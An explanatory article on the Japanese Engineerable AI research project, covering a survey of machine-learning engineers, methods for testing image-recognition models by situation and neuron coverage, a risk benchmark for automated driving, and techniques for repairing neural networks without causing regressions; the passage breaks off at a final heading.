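# The Engineerable AI (eAI) project: testing and assuring machine-learning components

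## The project and the survey of 278 engineers

Engineerable AI (eAI) was a Japanese research project on how to build, test and correct systems with machine-learning components. The behaviour of such a component, for example the image recogniser in a car, comes from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Fuyuki Ishikawa of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo led the project, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government funding body, paid for it. The full-scale phase ran from January 2021 to March 2025, after two years of exploratory research. Ishikawa started from the view that companies could already build such systems without much trouble, but had no settled way to fit one to a particular product's needs or to show that it was good enough to sell. Part of the evidence for this is a survey of 278 practitioners that predates the project.

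### Trained models and the missing specification

A conventional program follows rules that its engineers wrote down. For example, engineers can turn the rules for computing a tax bill into code, and anyone who doubts the result can check it against those rules. Nobody has managed to write adequate rules for telling a pedestrian from a motorcycle rider in a photograph. Engineers instead collect examples, such as photographs labelled with the right answers, and run a learning program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match the examples reasonably well. These numbers, called parameters, and the formula that uses them make up the trained model. A deep neural network (DNN), the type of model behind most image recognition, has millions of parameters or more, according to a press release from NII (2023), and they affect the results for different kinds of object in interconnected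 ways.

Ishikawa and Tokumoto (2019), in *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証* ("Testing and verifying machine-learning systems"), describe the move from ordinary software development to machine learning as a change from deduction to induction. In ordinary development, the developer and the customer agree beforehand on what the system must do, and the work is finished when the system does it. A trained model has no such specification. Engineers choose the training data and the learning program, which determine the model's behaviour only indirectly, and the data specify the correct output only for the examples they contain. Engineers also can't say in advance how well the model will perform, or clearly separate what it can do from what it can't. This is a serious gap for safety-critical products, which are usually shown to be safe by checking them against their requirements and design. *Engineering Problems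 in Machine Learning Systems*, which takes automated driving as its example, proposes to close the gap by breaking the training of a model down into requirements, design and verification.

Testing suffers most directly. A test needs an oracle, the field's word for whatever the tester uses to decide which output is right. For a robot choosing its next movement, there may be no single right answer. For a photograph of a street there is one, but people have to label the pictures, which costs a lot of money. Even with labels, a failed test is less informative than it is for an ordinary program, where a wrong answer means there is a bug. A trained model will always give some wrong answers, so one more may point to a defect in the data or in the learning program, or to nothing in particular. Ishikawa and Tokumoto point out that a model can also reach a decent score despite a real defect in its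 training, and then nobody notices the defect. Feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and waiting for a crash, a long-used technique, doesn't help much either, because a neural network hardly ever crashes and returns an answer whether or not it is right.

That leaves accuracy, the share of test inputs the model gets right. It's a sensible first measure but a poor guide to safety. It depends on the test inputs, which may be very different from what a car meets on the road. It also counts every error equally, although a car that fails to recognise a vehicle far ahead will not crash because of it. And an average hides where the errors fall. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test images show a pedestrian in fog. A model that misses all 20 and gets everything else right scores 98%. Ishikawa (2023), in *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, a talk on techniques for tailoring AI to requirements,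 made the same point with a model that is right at least 85% of the time. A hospital may want the model to find a rare condition, and a carmaker may want fewer errors of several dangerous types, but the average doesn't show whether it meets either need. This is why there is interest in measuring accuracy separately by attribute, for example for foggy scenes or red cars.

### From three exploratory studies to one project

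JST supported the work through a programme that starts with small exploratory studies and later gives some of them full-scale funding. One of these studies, "Value Creation by Reliable Machine Learning-based Systems", known as QAML, began on 15 November 2018 under Nobukazu Yoshioka, also of NII. It aimed to combine software engineering, with its logic and explicit rules, with the statistical methods of machine learning. Yoshioka's report on the study's first months, *年次報告書（探索研究）*, describes a search more for problems than for solutions. The team reviewed other bodies' surveys, held workshops, and interviewed two companies that sold AI systems and two that used them.

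Those interviews, held in February 2019, turned up practical complaints. Each company had its own way of judging whether its data and models were good enough, and wanted a general standard. Developers of ordinary software leave design documents and test data for whoever maintains the system, but nobody had worked out what to leave for a trained model, or in what form. Developers also struggled to find out why a model had given a wrong answer. QAML then included 18 people from 12 companies and 16 from six academic institutions, so it had close contact with the people facing these problems.

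In 2020 QAML merged with two other exploratory studies. JST's project page, *Engineerable AI Techniques for Practical Applications of High-Quality Machine Learning-based Systems*, lists both. Toshimitsu Ushio had led one on supervisory controllers derived from data with the help of formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system), and Kenji Suzuki had led the other, on deep-learning models that handle symbolic data as well as images. Ishikawa took over as leader of the combined project, now called Engineerable AI. The exploratory phase ended on 31 December 2020 and the full-scale phase started the next day.

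Eight groups took part in the full-scale phase. NII, Kyushu University and the University of Tokyo worked on correcting trained models and on the application to driving. Suzuki's group at the Institute of Science Tokyo worked on learning from small amounts of data, and Hokkaido University worked on models that can handle structure. Waseda University developed ways to describe the requirements and risks of a whole system and link them to the model inside it. The National Cancer Center and the radiology department at Keio University collected and prepared medical data.

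Ishikawa attributed the problems with existing AI to two causes, and the project developed techniques to address each. One cause is that existing AI needs a lot of data. Ishikawa estimated in a 2023 talk that an ordinary deep-learning project has to collect and prepare at least 100,000 examples, and nobody has that many for a rare disease. The project therefore built human knowledge into the model. For instance, Suzuki's group trained networks to rate how closely an image resembles a reference picture of a lesion, instead of sorting images into "lesion" and "no lesion", and got reliable diagnoses from about 100 training examples. Adding knowledge of the lesion's shape made the diagnoses more reliable.

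The other cause is lack of control. A developer can add data and retrain to improve performance in one situation, but retraining changes the whole model, which may then fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. To address this, the project borrowed from automatic debugging, in which a tool identifies the lines of a program that are likely to be at fault. The equivalent for a network, called DNN repair, is to find the parameters that contribute most to an error and change only those.

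The project tried out these techniques in medicine and driving, and chose these fields based on talks with people who worked in them. In the final report on the exploratory phase, *終了報告書（探索研究）*, Ishikawa writes that the medical side worried about a shortage of specialists and the uneven quality of care, and that existing AI didn't help with unusual lesions, for which large datasets don't exist. People in transport wanted to keep improving the safety of a driving system, but couldn't update the AI in one respect without disturbing it in others.

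In *終了報告書（本格研究）*, the final report on the full-scale phase, Ishikawa reports that the project's medical work cut the number of lesions missed by earlier AI by more than 50% for rare, atypical forms of two major cancers. The driving trial improved more than half of 16 measures of misclassification. It also had to contribute to a safety argument, a structured case that a driving function is safe enough.

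### What the survey asked, and whom

The survey appears in a 2019 paper by Ishikawa and Yoshioka, "How do engineers perceive difficulties in engineering of machine-learning systems?". They collected the data in June and July 2018, and the answers show what a fairly large group of practitioners found difficult at the time. The same two researchers later planned research on those difficulties. Because the survey took place more than three months before even the exploratory research began, it isn't a result of the eAI project and can't be used to judge whether the project helped anyone.

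Respondents filled in a web form. The invitation went out through a new Japanese research group on machine-learning engineering (MLSE), which Ishikawa chaired, and through software engineering groups, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, mailing lists for data scientists, and social media. *高信頼な機械学習応用システム*, a poster on reliable machine-learning systems by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues, gives a breakdown of the 278 valid responses. By industry, 31% came from manufacturing, 23% from software companies, 23% from information-processing services, 6% from education, 6% from internet companies and 3% from finance. By job, 34% of respondents worked in research and development, 26% in software development and 7% in corporate IT departments. Only 2%, or five or six people, worked in quality control or quality assurance. The survey's finding that testing is hard therefore mostly reflects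 the views of people who build models.

The questionnaire listed eight activities: making decisions with customers about development and operation, collecting and managing training data, designing the architecture, testing and assuring quality, operating the system, debugging it, updating it, and managing the project. For each, respondents chose one of these answers:

- The usual methods, frameworks and tools suffice.
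- Specialised methods, frameworks and tools are already usable to some extent.
- The existing way of thinking still applies, but the methods and tools are immature, which time will probably mend.
- The existing way of thinking hardly works any more, and the activity needs fundamentally new thinking.
- Don't know.

*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports that testing and making decisions with customers were the most difficult activities. For testing and quality assurance, 40% of respondents chose the most drastic answer, that the activity needs fundamentally new thinking.

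The 40% is better evidence that respondents felt their usual practices had failed them than that the field had no ideas. The questionnaire explained that "new" thinking could include approaches that people had already proposed but that had never become mainstream. Much of what Ishikawa and Tokumoto recommend for testing fits this description. One example is metamorphic testing, which comes from older software engineering and was invented for programs with no oracle. Nobody can say whether a shop's list of recommended products is correct, but if the tester removes the top product from the purchase data and runs the program again, the second and third products should move up to first and second. If they don't, the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct list. If the tester adds artificial rain or fog to a picture of the road, a driving model should still choose nearly the same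 steering angle. A respondent who had such methods in mind could reasonably have ticked either "fundamentally new thinking" or "immature tools".

Respondents, who also gave 127 free-text answers, attributed their difficulties to the imperfection of trained models, the lack of an oracle and uncertainty about how a model will behave. All three causes are properties of the technology, and they explain the trouble with customers about as well as the trouble with testing. Ishikawa described the customer's side in an interview for *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* (2018), an issue of the institute's magazine, NII Today, on software engineering for machine learning. A company that orders a payroll system can discuss its value, agree on a price and sign a contract. With machine learning, the contractor doesn't know what accuracy is possible until the model exists. The contractor can never promise 100% accuracy,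 and the customer can always say afterwards that the accuracy is too low.

The common way around this was to build a trial version first and start the real project only if the trial worked. Ishikawa was critical of the results, because many companies got stuck in trials, which became known as "PoC poverty" (PoC for proof of concept), and a model that did well on the trial data could still do badly on the real data. Ishikawa and Tokumoto add that customers have trouble saying what level of performance would satisfy them when perfection isn't possible. Sometimes the developers and the customer have to change the requirement halfway through, for example by accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

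### Which qualities mattered

The survey also asked respondents which qualities had been important in their past projects and which would be important in future ones. The figures come from the poster's chart.

| Quality | Important in past projects | Expected to be important in future |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing or explainable outputs | 71% | 64.7% |
| Handling varied inputs | 37.6% | 39% |
| Appealing, interesting or varied outputs | 29% | 32% |
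| Long-term maintenance and changing conditions | 27.3% | 43.9% |
| Safety | 16.3% | 26.4% |
| Security | 11.4% | 23% |
| Privacy | 10.2% | 17.5% |

The drop in explainability from 71% for past projects to 64.7% for future ones probably doesn't mean that fewer people chose it. These percentages can't all be shares of 278 people, because some of them don't correspond to a whole number of respondents. They do fit a base of 245 for past projects and 269 for future ones, presumably because some respondents had no past project to report on. On those bases, 174 people chose explainability in each case, and the percentage fell only because the second base is larger.

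The rise in safety is better supported. By the same calculation, 40 people chose it for the past and 71 for the future. Respondents could choose several qualities, and they chose more for the future (about two and a half each, against two for the past), which helped raise the count for every quality. But safety's share of all choices also grew, from 8% to nearly 11%. Maintenance gained the most, rising from 67 people to 118. This is roughly what one would expect in a field where many projects were still trials and few people had yet had to keep a model running for years.

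These answers don't quite match the direction that eAI later took. Safety was a minority concern even for future projects, and eAI largely left explainability, the clear favourite, to others. In a 2023 talk, Ishikawa explicitly distinguished explainable AI from engineerable AI. Explainable AI attaches a reason to an output, such as the part of a scan that led the model to report a cancer. Engineerable AI was meant to give engineers something to do about it when the output is wrong. That choice is defensible and arguably more useful for a carmaker, but the survey answers that support it are those about testing and customers, not those about qualities.

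### How far the results carry

The survey's main weakness is self-selection. People chose whether to respond, and because the invitation also went round on social media, there is no way to know how many ignored it. Ishikawa had helped to start the MLSE group because engineers were struggling with machine learning and the old methods weren't working for them. Engineers who were happy with those methods had less reason to join the group or answer its survey. This probably raised the share of respondents who called for fundamentally new thinking, though by an unknown amount. Yoshioka wrote in the same issue of NII Today that more than 70% of the group's participants came from companies, so it was not just a group of academics.

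The Japanese sample matters most for the result on customers. The difficulty that Ishikawa described arises between a company that orders a system and a contractor that has to commit to a price. A firm that builds models for its own website also has arguments about accuracy, but it has no such contract and might well have rated this activity as easier. The testing result should generalize better, since the lack of a test oracle is the same problem in any country.

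Research from outside Japan gives this finding some support. Wan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, interviewed 14 practitioners and surveyed 342 more in 26 countries. They found significant differences between machine-learning projects and other software projects in requirements, design, testing and process. They didn't compare how difficult each activity is, but testing and requirements (which are largely what engineers settle with a customer) appear again in their much wider sample from about the same time.

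Later work raises more doubt about the explanation than about the finding. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) traces problems to poor tooling, the way companies organise the work and limited knowledge. These causes are closer to "immature tools" than to "fundamentally new thinking", and engineers can fix them without a new theory of testing. The study's questionnaire had only 21 respondents, too few to overturn earlier conclusions. Still, many people were new to machine learning in 2018, and they may have blamed the technology for problems that came partly from their own inexperience.

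The best later comparison is a survey by Kalinowski and colleagues, which gathered 188 responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022. It doesn't depend on one country and is almost four years more recent, but it had fewer respondents than the Japanese survey. Both surveys closed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and their respondents mostly knew models that a team had trained for one task on data it had chosen itself. An engineer who builds a product on somebody else's general-purpose language model has even less of a specification to work from, and usually can't inspect the training data. The 2018 figures don't show how such an engineer would rate the eight activities. They remain more relevant to an image recogniser in a car, which a developer still trains for a known task.

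## Testing a model situation by situation

A carmaker can list the conditions in which its cars will drive and test how well the image recogniser performs in each. *Concepts in Quality Assessment for Machine Learning* (Ishikawa, 2018) proposed a framework for doing this systematically. Any claim about a trained model rests on the few inputs that engineers tried out of an enormous number, so under the framework they record what they tried and what evidence it gave, and can later use those records in a safety argument. The paper predates eAI. ERATO HASUO, a separate JST project on the mathematics of systems design, funded it.

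### Accuracy by group

The poster by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues includes a sample of such records. For one image from a car's camera, the situation is "sunrise" and the weather is "cloudy". The records also have fields for the source of a value (here, a weather report) and the confidence in it ("middle"). The confidence field is useful because a weather report covers a whole district, and the sky above the camera may have looked different. The test set has its own record, which gives the number of misty images as 2,000.

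Engineers first check these records against a specification of what the test set must contain. They then run the model, calculate its accuracy for each attribute and compare the results with the requirements. If the accuracy for a group is below the requirement, they retrain the model. They repeat all the checks after any change.

The poster uses a table of invented numbers to show why the last step matters. In the example, engineers add examples to the training data, and overall accuracy, the usual measure, rises from 78% to 82%. But the breakdown by attribute shows that the weak areas have moved and that there are more of them.

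| Situation (invented data) | Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 500 | 410 (82%) | 460 (92%) |
| Rain | 200 | 160 (80%) | 172 (86%) |
| Fog | 100 | 50 (50%) | 80 (80%) |
| Night | 100 | 80 (80%) | 55 (55%) |
| Sunrise | 100 | 80 (80%) | 53 (53%) |
| All | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 820 (82%) |

Suppose the requirement is 60% in every situation. The old model fails it only in fog, and the new one fails it at night and at sunrise. The new model gets 92 more images right in the first three groups and 52 fewer in the last two, for a net gain of 40. So it gets at least 52 images wrong that the old model got right. The number may be higher, because a group that improves overall can still contain new errors. Whether the update is worthwhile depends on the product. A delivery robot that works only by day should probably get it, but a commuter's car shouldn't.

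Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. If a model is right with probability p on a group of n independent images, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about ±18 percentage points with 20 foggy images and about ±2 with 2,000. This is a good reason to specify how many foggy images the set must contain. But combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Five kinds of weather, four times of day and six car colours make 120 combinations, so 2,000 images of each would mean labelling 240,000 images.

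The method also finds only weaknesses that the recorded attributes can describe. If a model fails on reflections in wet asphalt and no attribute covers them, the average for rain hides those errors. The poster mentions ongoing work to combine the situations that matter for the requirements with those that matter because of what the model itself responds to. Identifying the second kind requires looking inside the network.

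### Searching for new test inputs

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of a program their tests cover by counting the statements or branches that the tests run. A European space-engineering standard requires tests to run 100% of statements at two of its criticality levels. This measure is nearly worthless for a neural network because, as Ishikawa and Tokumoto point out, a tester can easily run every branch of its code without trying much of its behaviour.

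Researchers therefore count neurons, the small units that make up a network and pass numbers from one layer to the next. A 2017 tool called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If four of nine neurons exceed the threshold during testing, coverage is 44%.

Lei Ma and Jianjun Zhao, who later worked on eAI at Kyushu University, helped to develop finer measures. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepGauge* that neurons differ greatly in their normal range, so a threshold that suits one is meaningless for another. They recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and divided that range into k equal sections, with k set to 1,000 or 10,000. The "k-multisection" coverage is the share of all neurons' sections that the tests reach. Outputs outside the range count as corner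 cases. Each neuron has two corner regions, one above its range and one below, and boundary coverage is the share of these regions that the tests reach.

For example, if a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, test inputs that produce 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, or 40%. An input that produces 12 doesn't change this figure but reaches the upper corner region. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary test data mostly stay inside the normal range, so corner cases get little testing. Chinese grants and one from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science funded DeepGauge, so it isn't an eAI result.

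Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) used these measures to guide an automatic search in *DeepHunter*. It isn't an eAI result either, since it came out in September 2018, two months before the exploratory QAML study began. DeepHunter starts from images that the model classifies correctly and alters them in eight ways: contrast, brightness, blur, noise, shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation. Each image may undergo only one of the last four changes, which are geometric. For the first four, the tool lets either a small fraction of the pixels change by any amount or any number of pixels change by a limited amount. If an altered image changes the model's answer, the tool saves it as an error. Otherwise, the tool returns the image to the pool for further alteration if it raised coverage. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes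 other tools that search with genetic algorithms or Monte Carlo tree search.

Xie and colleagues ran the search on seven image classifiers, with a 24-hour limit. Average k-multisection coverage rose from 28.8% to 75.8%, and boundary coverage from 0.4% to 10.8%. Models with nearly equal scores on ordinary tests also differed more on the generated images. Two versions of a digit recogniser, saved at different stages of training, scored 98.3% and 98.9% on the standard test set, but 88.4% and 96.9% on images from a search guided by boundary coverage.

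### Checking answers that nobody has labelled

A search like this produces thousands of new, unlabelled images. DeepHunter therefore relies on metamorphic testing, assuming that each altered image keeps the label of the original. It limits the alterations to keep this assumption true.

When the output is a number, the tester also has to decide how much it may change. For the steering test with artificial rain or fog, Ishikawa and Tokumoto say that the squared difference between the old and new angles must not exceed the network's mean squared error on its training data. If that error is 9 square degrees, the rain or fog may change the steering angle by at most 3 degrees.

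Metamorphic tests can also check the learning program. If engineers swap the colour channels in every image, train a new model on those images and test it on swapped images, its classifications should match the original model's. If they don't, the program may have a bug. Without an oracle to give the correct outputs, engineers can also compare two systems built for the same task, or an old version with a new one, and examine the cases where they disagree most.

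All of these tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so a model can pass by mistaking a pedestrian for a signpost in both clear weather and rain. The tests can therefore add to a labelled test set but can't replace it. Someone also has to specify correctly how the outputs should relate. For example, adding enough artificial fog to an image of a pedestrian changes the correct answer from "pedestrian" to "can't tell".

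### Does coverage find faults?

Ma and colleagues warned that higher coverage does not necessarily mean new defects. Their evidence for the new criteria was that adversarial images (images with tiny changes designed to fool a network) raised coverage under those criteria but barely changed plain neuron coverage. This shows that some images that cause errors also raise coverage, but the errors may not be the reason, since a strange image that causes no error might raise it just as much.

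The DeepHunter results also fit the sceptics' case quite well. A search guided by k-multisection coverage raised average coverage by 47 points and found about 34,600 images that caused errors. A search guided by a criterion based on the least active neurons raised coverage on that criterion by only 4 points but found about 54,200. The two scales aren't comparable, so these results don't refute the case for coverage. Still, a tester couldn't have predicted from the gain in coverage which search would find more errors.

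Defenders of coverage can reply that it was meant to guide a search, not to serve as a pass mark. That seems right, but coverage would then have to guide the search better than the alternatives researchers now have. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies that found only a limited correlation between neuron coverage and a network's decision logic. The paper presents SUNTest, a tool that counts how often each neuron is active when the model is right and when it is wrong. SUNTest labels neurons "suspicious" if their activity is associated with wrong answers, and it favours altered images that activate them. It also favours variety, because many failures may share the same fault. On eight classifiers, SUNTest found up to about 81 more distinct types of fault than existing generators did.

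Another option is to search for violations of a requirement, without considering neurons. *Tailoring AI Systems to Meet Requirements* (Ishikawa, 2025) takes this approach to testing and tuning automated driving systems. An optimiser runs the search, and its target depends on what the particular system must do or avoid. For a carmaker this looks more useful than a coverage score, because it connects a failed test to something the product has to do.

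### Unrealistic inputs

A test generator can also produce images that no camera would ever take. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how often this happens. They trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, on the same data as the model under test, to estimate how probable an image is given that data. They chose the cut-off that best separated the model's own kind of data from an unrelated dataset, and counted anything below it as invalid. By this standard, an average of 42% of the tests from three well-known generators were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. DeepHunter, which limits how much an image can be altered, was not among the three.

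Invalid tests waste the time of whoever examines the failures, and they also distort coverage. In a small digit recogniser with 52 neurons, 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons (69.2%). Adding 100 invalid images raised this to 42 (80.8%). In ordinary software, bad input mostly exercises the code that rejects it. A neural network usually has no separate part for rejecting bad input, so invalid images are processed by the same network as valid ones and raise the coverage score.

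To fix this, Dola and colleagues made the generator look for images that serve its original goal and also have a high probability under the second network. This eliminated the invalid tests and produced more valid ones. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) says that methods of this type find more meaningful faults but can't guarantee safety.

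A strict filter could also throw away the rare scenes that a carmaker most needs to test, because "valid" here means "similar to the training data". A mattress lying on the motorway, for example, may not resemble anything in that data. Attributes help somewhat, because engineers can state which conditions the car must handle whether or not the training set has many examples of them. Later work by Dola and colleagues, listed in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), takes a similar approach. It measures coverage over combinations of input features and deliberately generates rare inputs as well as diverse ones.

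### Starting from real failures

A developer whose system is already in use can also get difficult inputs from the images it got wrong. There are usually too few of these to retrain on directly, because the model would just learn those cases. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) instead uses them for style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another while keeping its content. If the model failed on a foggy photograph, DeepRepair applies the foggy look to ordinary training images, which already have labels. It sorts the failed images into five clusters, picks reference images mostly from near the centres, mixes in general alterations such as rotation, and retrains the network to give the same answer for the original and altered versions of each training image.

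The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including fog, snow, blur and noise. For each kind, Yu and colleagues gave DeepRepair 1,000 images that the network had misclassified and tested it on the remaining misclassified ones, so the original network scored 0% on the test images. On fog, the simplest of three networks reached 49% after DeepRepair, against 30% with AugMix, the best rival method. The advantage shrank with stronger networks. On the strongest, DeepRepair reached 67% on fog against 62% for AugMix, and AugMix did better on at least eight of the 15 kinds of damage.

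Accuracy on undamaged images held steady or improved, but that is an overall average, like the 78% and 82% in Ishikawa's example. Yu and colleagues also tested whether repairing one kind of damage hurt performance on the others, and found that performance on those improved too. However, the test images were again ones the original network had misclassified, so this check couldn't reveal new errors.

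It is unclear how much of DeepRepair should be credited to eAI. In *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception of Image Recognition* (2023), NII presents it as the Kyushu team's 2021 contribution to the project. But a preprint was out in November 2020, before the full-scale phase began. Zhao also held a separate grant from April 2019 to March 2022, with Ma as co-investigator. The grant's public record, KAKEN's *Automated Testing of Deep Learning Systems*, lists coverage criteria, test generation and automatic correction of defects among its results.

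## Judging errors by the harm they could cause on the road

Breaking accuracy down by attribute shows where a model makes errors, but it counts every error within a group equally. An error that makes a car brake needlessly might count the same as one that makes it fail to brake for a pedestrian. To distinguish such errors, eAI developed a safety benchmark with carmakers and safety specialists, then used it to judge whether correcting a network had made its errors less dangerous.

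### From a wrong label to a hazard

The benchmark links each type of misclassification to a scene, the accident that could follow and a risk level. *eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, a poster by Ishikawa, Yoshioka and colleagues on AI repair for the safety of automated driving, gives two sample rows.

| Misclassification type | Scene | Hazard | Risk level | Error rate | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
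| Pedestrian taken for motorcycle rider | Pedestrian in front of the car | The car hits the pedestrian without braking | 5 | 4% | Yes |
| Motorcycle rider taken for pedestrian | Vehicle close behind | The car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind | 3 | 35% | No |

Both rows involve the same two classes, confused in opposite directions. The harm also depends on the scene, since needless braking is mostly harmless on an empty road. The rows don't include the limits, but given the measured error rates and verdicts, the limit must be at least 4% for the first row and below 35% for the second. This model passes on the more dangerous error and fails on the less dangerous one because it makes the less dangerous one far more often.

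A working group that included people from automotive companies defined the benchmark. According to NII, the prototype used in 2023 sorted 12 misclassification types into three risk levels and combined them into one risk score. The sample rows include a risk level of 5, so either the three levels were not numbered 1 to 3 (they could have been 1, 3 and 5, for example) or the rows come from a different version. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the project revised the benchmark repeatedly and its final evaluation used 16 indicators.

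### When accuracy and risk disagree

A simple risk score multiplies the number of errors of each type by a weight for how dangerous that type is, then adds up the results. The table applies such a score to two versions of a model, each tested on the same 1,000 images. All the numbers, including the weights, are invented.

| Misclassification type (invented data) | Weight | Errors before | Errors after |
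|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian taken for rider | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rider taken for pedestrian | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Car taken for truck | 1 | 60 | 25 |
| All errors | | 100 | 70 |
| Accuracy | | 90% | 93% |
| Risk score (lower is better) | | 250 | 300 |

The new model makes 30 fewer errors, but it mistakes twice as many pedestrians for riders, and its risk score is 20% worse. If the weight for mistaking a pedestrian for a rider were 5 instead of 10, both models would score 200, and with any lower weight the new model would score better. The weights therefore determine which model is rated safer, which is a good reason to have safety specialists set them.

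A total also allows trade-offs that a carmaker may not want. Enough corrected errors on cars and trucks can outweigh an extra missed pedestrian. A separate limit for each type, like the verdicts in the sample rows, prevents this.

### Repairing one type of error at a time

If the benchmark shows that a model mistakes too many pedestrians for other objects, retraining it on more pedestrian images may take many attempts, as NII warns, and may increase other types of error. DNN repair changes far fewer parameters, at most a few dozen in the version on the project's poster.

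The project's methods build on *Arachne*, an earlier method from outside eAI that Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) proposed as an alternative to retraining. Arachne starts from images the network got wrong and gives each parameter in the last layer two scores. One is the gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if the parameter changed slightly. The other is the strength of the signal the parameter passes forward. Arachne selects the parameters that no other parameter beats on both scores. It then tries many sets of new values for them at once and moves each set towards the best values found so far. A set does well if it corrects wrong answers and keeps right ones unchanged.

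Arachne handles all the errors together, however dangerous they are. Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, in *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), split the job up. Their method, DistrRep, has three steps:

1. For each critical misclassification type, such as a person taken for a rider or a train taken for a bus, find the parameters most responsible.
2. Search separately for changes to those parameters that best correct that type.
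3. Merge the separate fixes into one network, taking the risk level of each type into account.

The merge is necessary because the fixes can conflict. For example, two fixes may need different values for the same parameter. The risk levels give a basis for choosing between them.

Li Calsi and colleagues tested DistrRep on three networks with a dataset of driving images, using risk levels that their partners in the car industry had specified. DistrRep was more effective than methods based on retraining and than repair methods that ignore risk. Part of its lead over the methods that ignore risk must come from targeting risk, which is also what the tests measured. The result is still useful to carmakers, because they want repairs to target risk. In later work described on the project's poster, mostly the same team found that the parameters responsible for an error can change during a repair.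 Locating them again during the search gave better results than locating them once at the start.

Another eAI method, *ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), changes a network's structure as well as its parameters. It looks for a vulnerable block, meaning a group of layers, and then searches for a better structure and better parameters for that block together. Qi, Wang and colleagues report gains in both accuracy and robustness. Engineers can combine this method with the other repair methods.

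### Fixing errors without causing new ones

In a safety-critical product, a regression creates a lot of extra work even when overall accuracy rises. Engineers may have examined every known failure and explained why each is tolerable, and they have to repeat some of that work for every new failure. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022), a joint study by Fujitsu and NII, used a network's training history to limit regressions.

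Training passes over the data many times, and developers can save the network after each pass. NeuRecover compares the final network with the one saved a pass earlier to find which images the network newly gets wrong and which it newly gets right. It picks parameters that changed a lot during that pass and strongly affect the newly wrong images, but leaves out those that strongly affect the newly right ones. It then searches for new values for the selected parameters, much as Arachne does.

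One experiment tried to correct a network's errors on cats in the CIFAR-10 photographs. The original network classified about 8,088 of 10,000 test images correctly and misclassified about 339 cats. The counts here are calculated from the average rates that Tokui and colleagues report for this network.

| Method | Cats corrected | New errors | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 40 | +0.3 points |
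| Arachne | 113 | 301 | −1.0 points |
| Retraining | 59 | 400 | +1.2 points |

Retraining gives higher accuracy than NeuRecover and corrects more of the cat images (59 against 16), but it causes ten times as many new errors (400 against 40). The choice between them therefore depends on how much each new error matters. In a photo-sorting app it matters very little, so retraining is clearly better. In a car, where somebody has to investigate each failure, NeuRecover's result may be easier to accept, though neither looks very good.

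NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne is less certain. Arachne's code was not public, so Tokui and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) later compared 16 methods under uniform conditions and got the opposite result. On the three datasets where both tools ran, NeuRecover caused new errors on 1.38%, 0.96% and 1.37% of test images, and Arachne on 0.41%, 0.17% and 0.75%.

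*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Fujitsu also tried to eliminate regressions altogether. The network sorted cars into seven classes, and the trial used 10,186 car images that the company had collected with security applications in mind. Nobody had recorded the network's training history, so the team used NeuRecoverLite, a simplified tool that doesn't need it. They tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each ten times.

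The results depended on which errors the team tried to correct. For partly hidden cars, overall accuracy held up, but the network misclassified some images it had previously classified correctly (regressions). For cars seen from the front or back, some settings caused no regressions on the test images, but accuracy rose only slightly, and even less when such views had been rare in training and became common later. When the team demanded no regressions on either the training or the test images, the repair corrected very few errors, sometimes one or none. The team also warns that nobody can rule out regressions on unseen data. The settings it highlights are those that did best in a manual search, so new images could well reveal regressions.

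The trial also showed how sensitive repair is to the way the search scores each candidate. The main part of the score was

share of target errors corrected + α × share of sampled correct images that stay correct,

where α sets how heavily regressions count. With α at 6 and a sample of 500 correct images, each regression cost 6/500, or 0.012. Doubling the sample to 1,000 halved that cost, and regressions increased, although one would expect more data to help. The score also gave every correction the same value, so the search favoured errors that were easy to fix. Nakagawa and colleagues conclude that future methods should take difficulty and importance into account. DistrRep already does this for importance.

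### Repair compared with retraining

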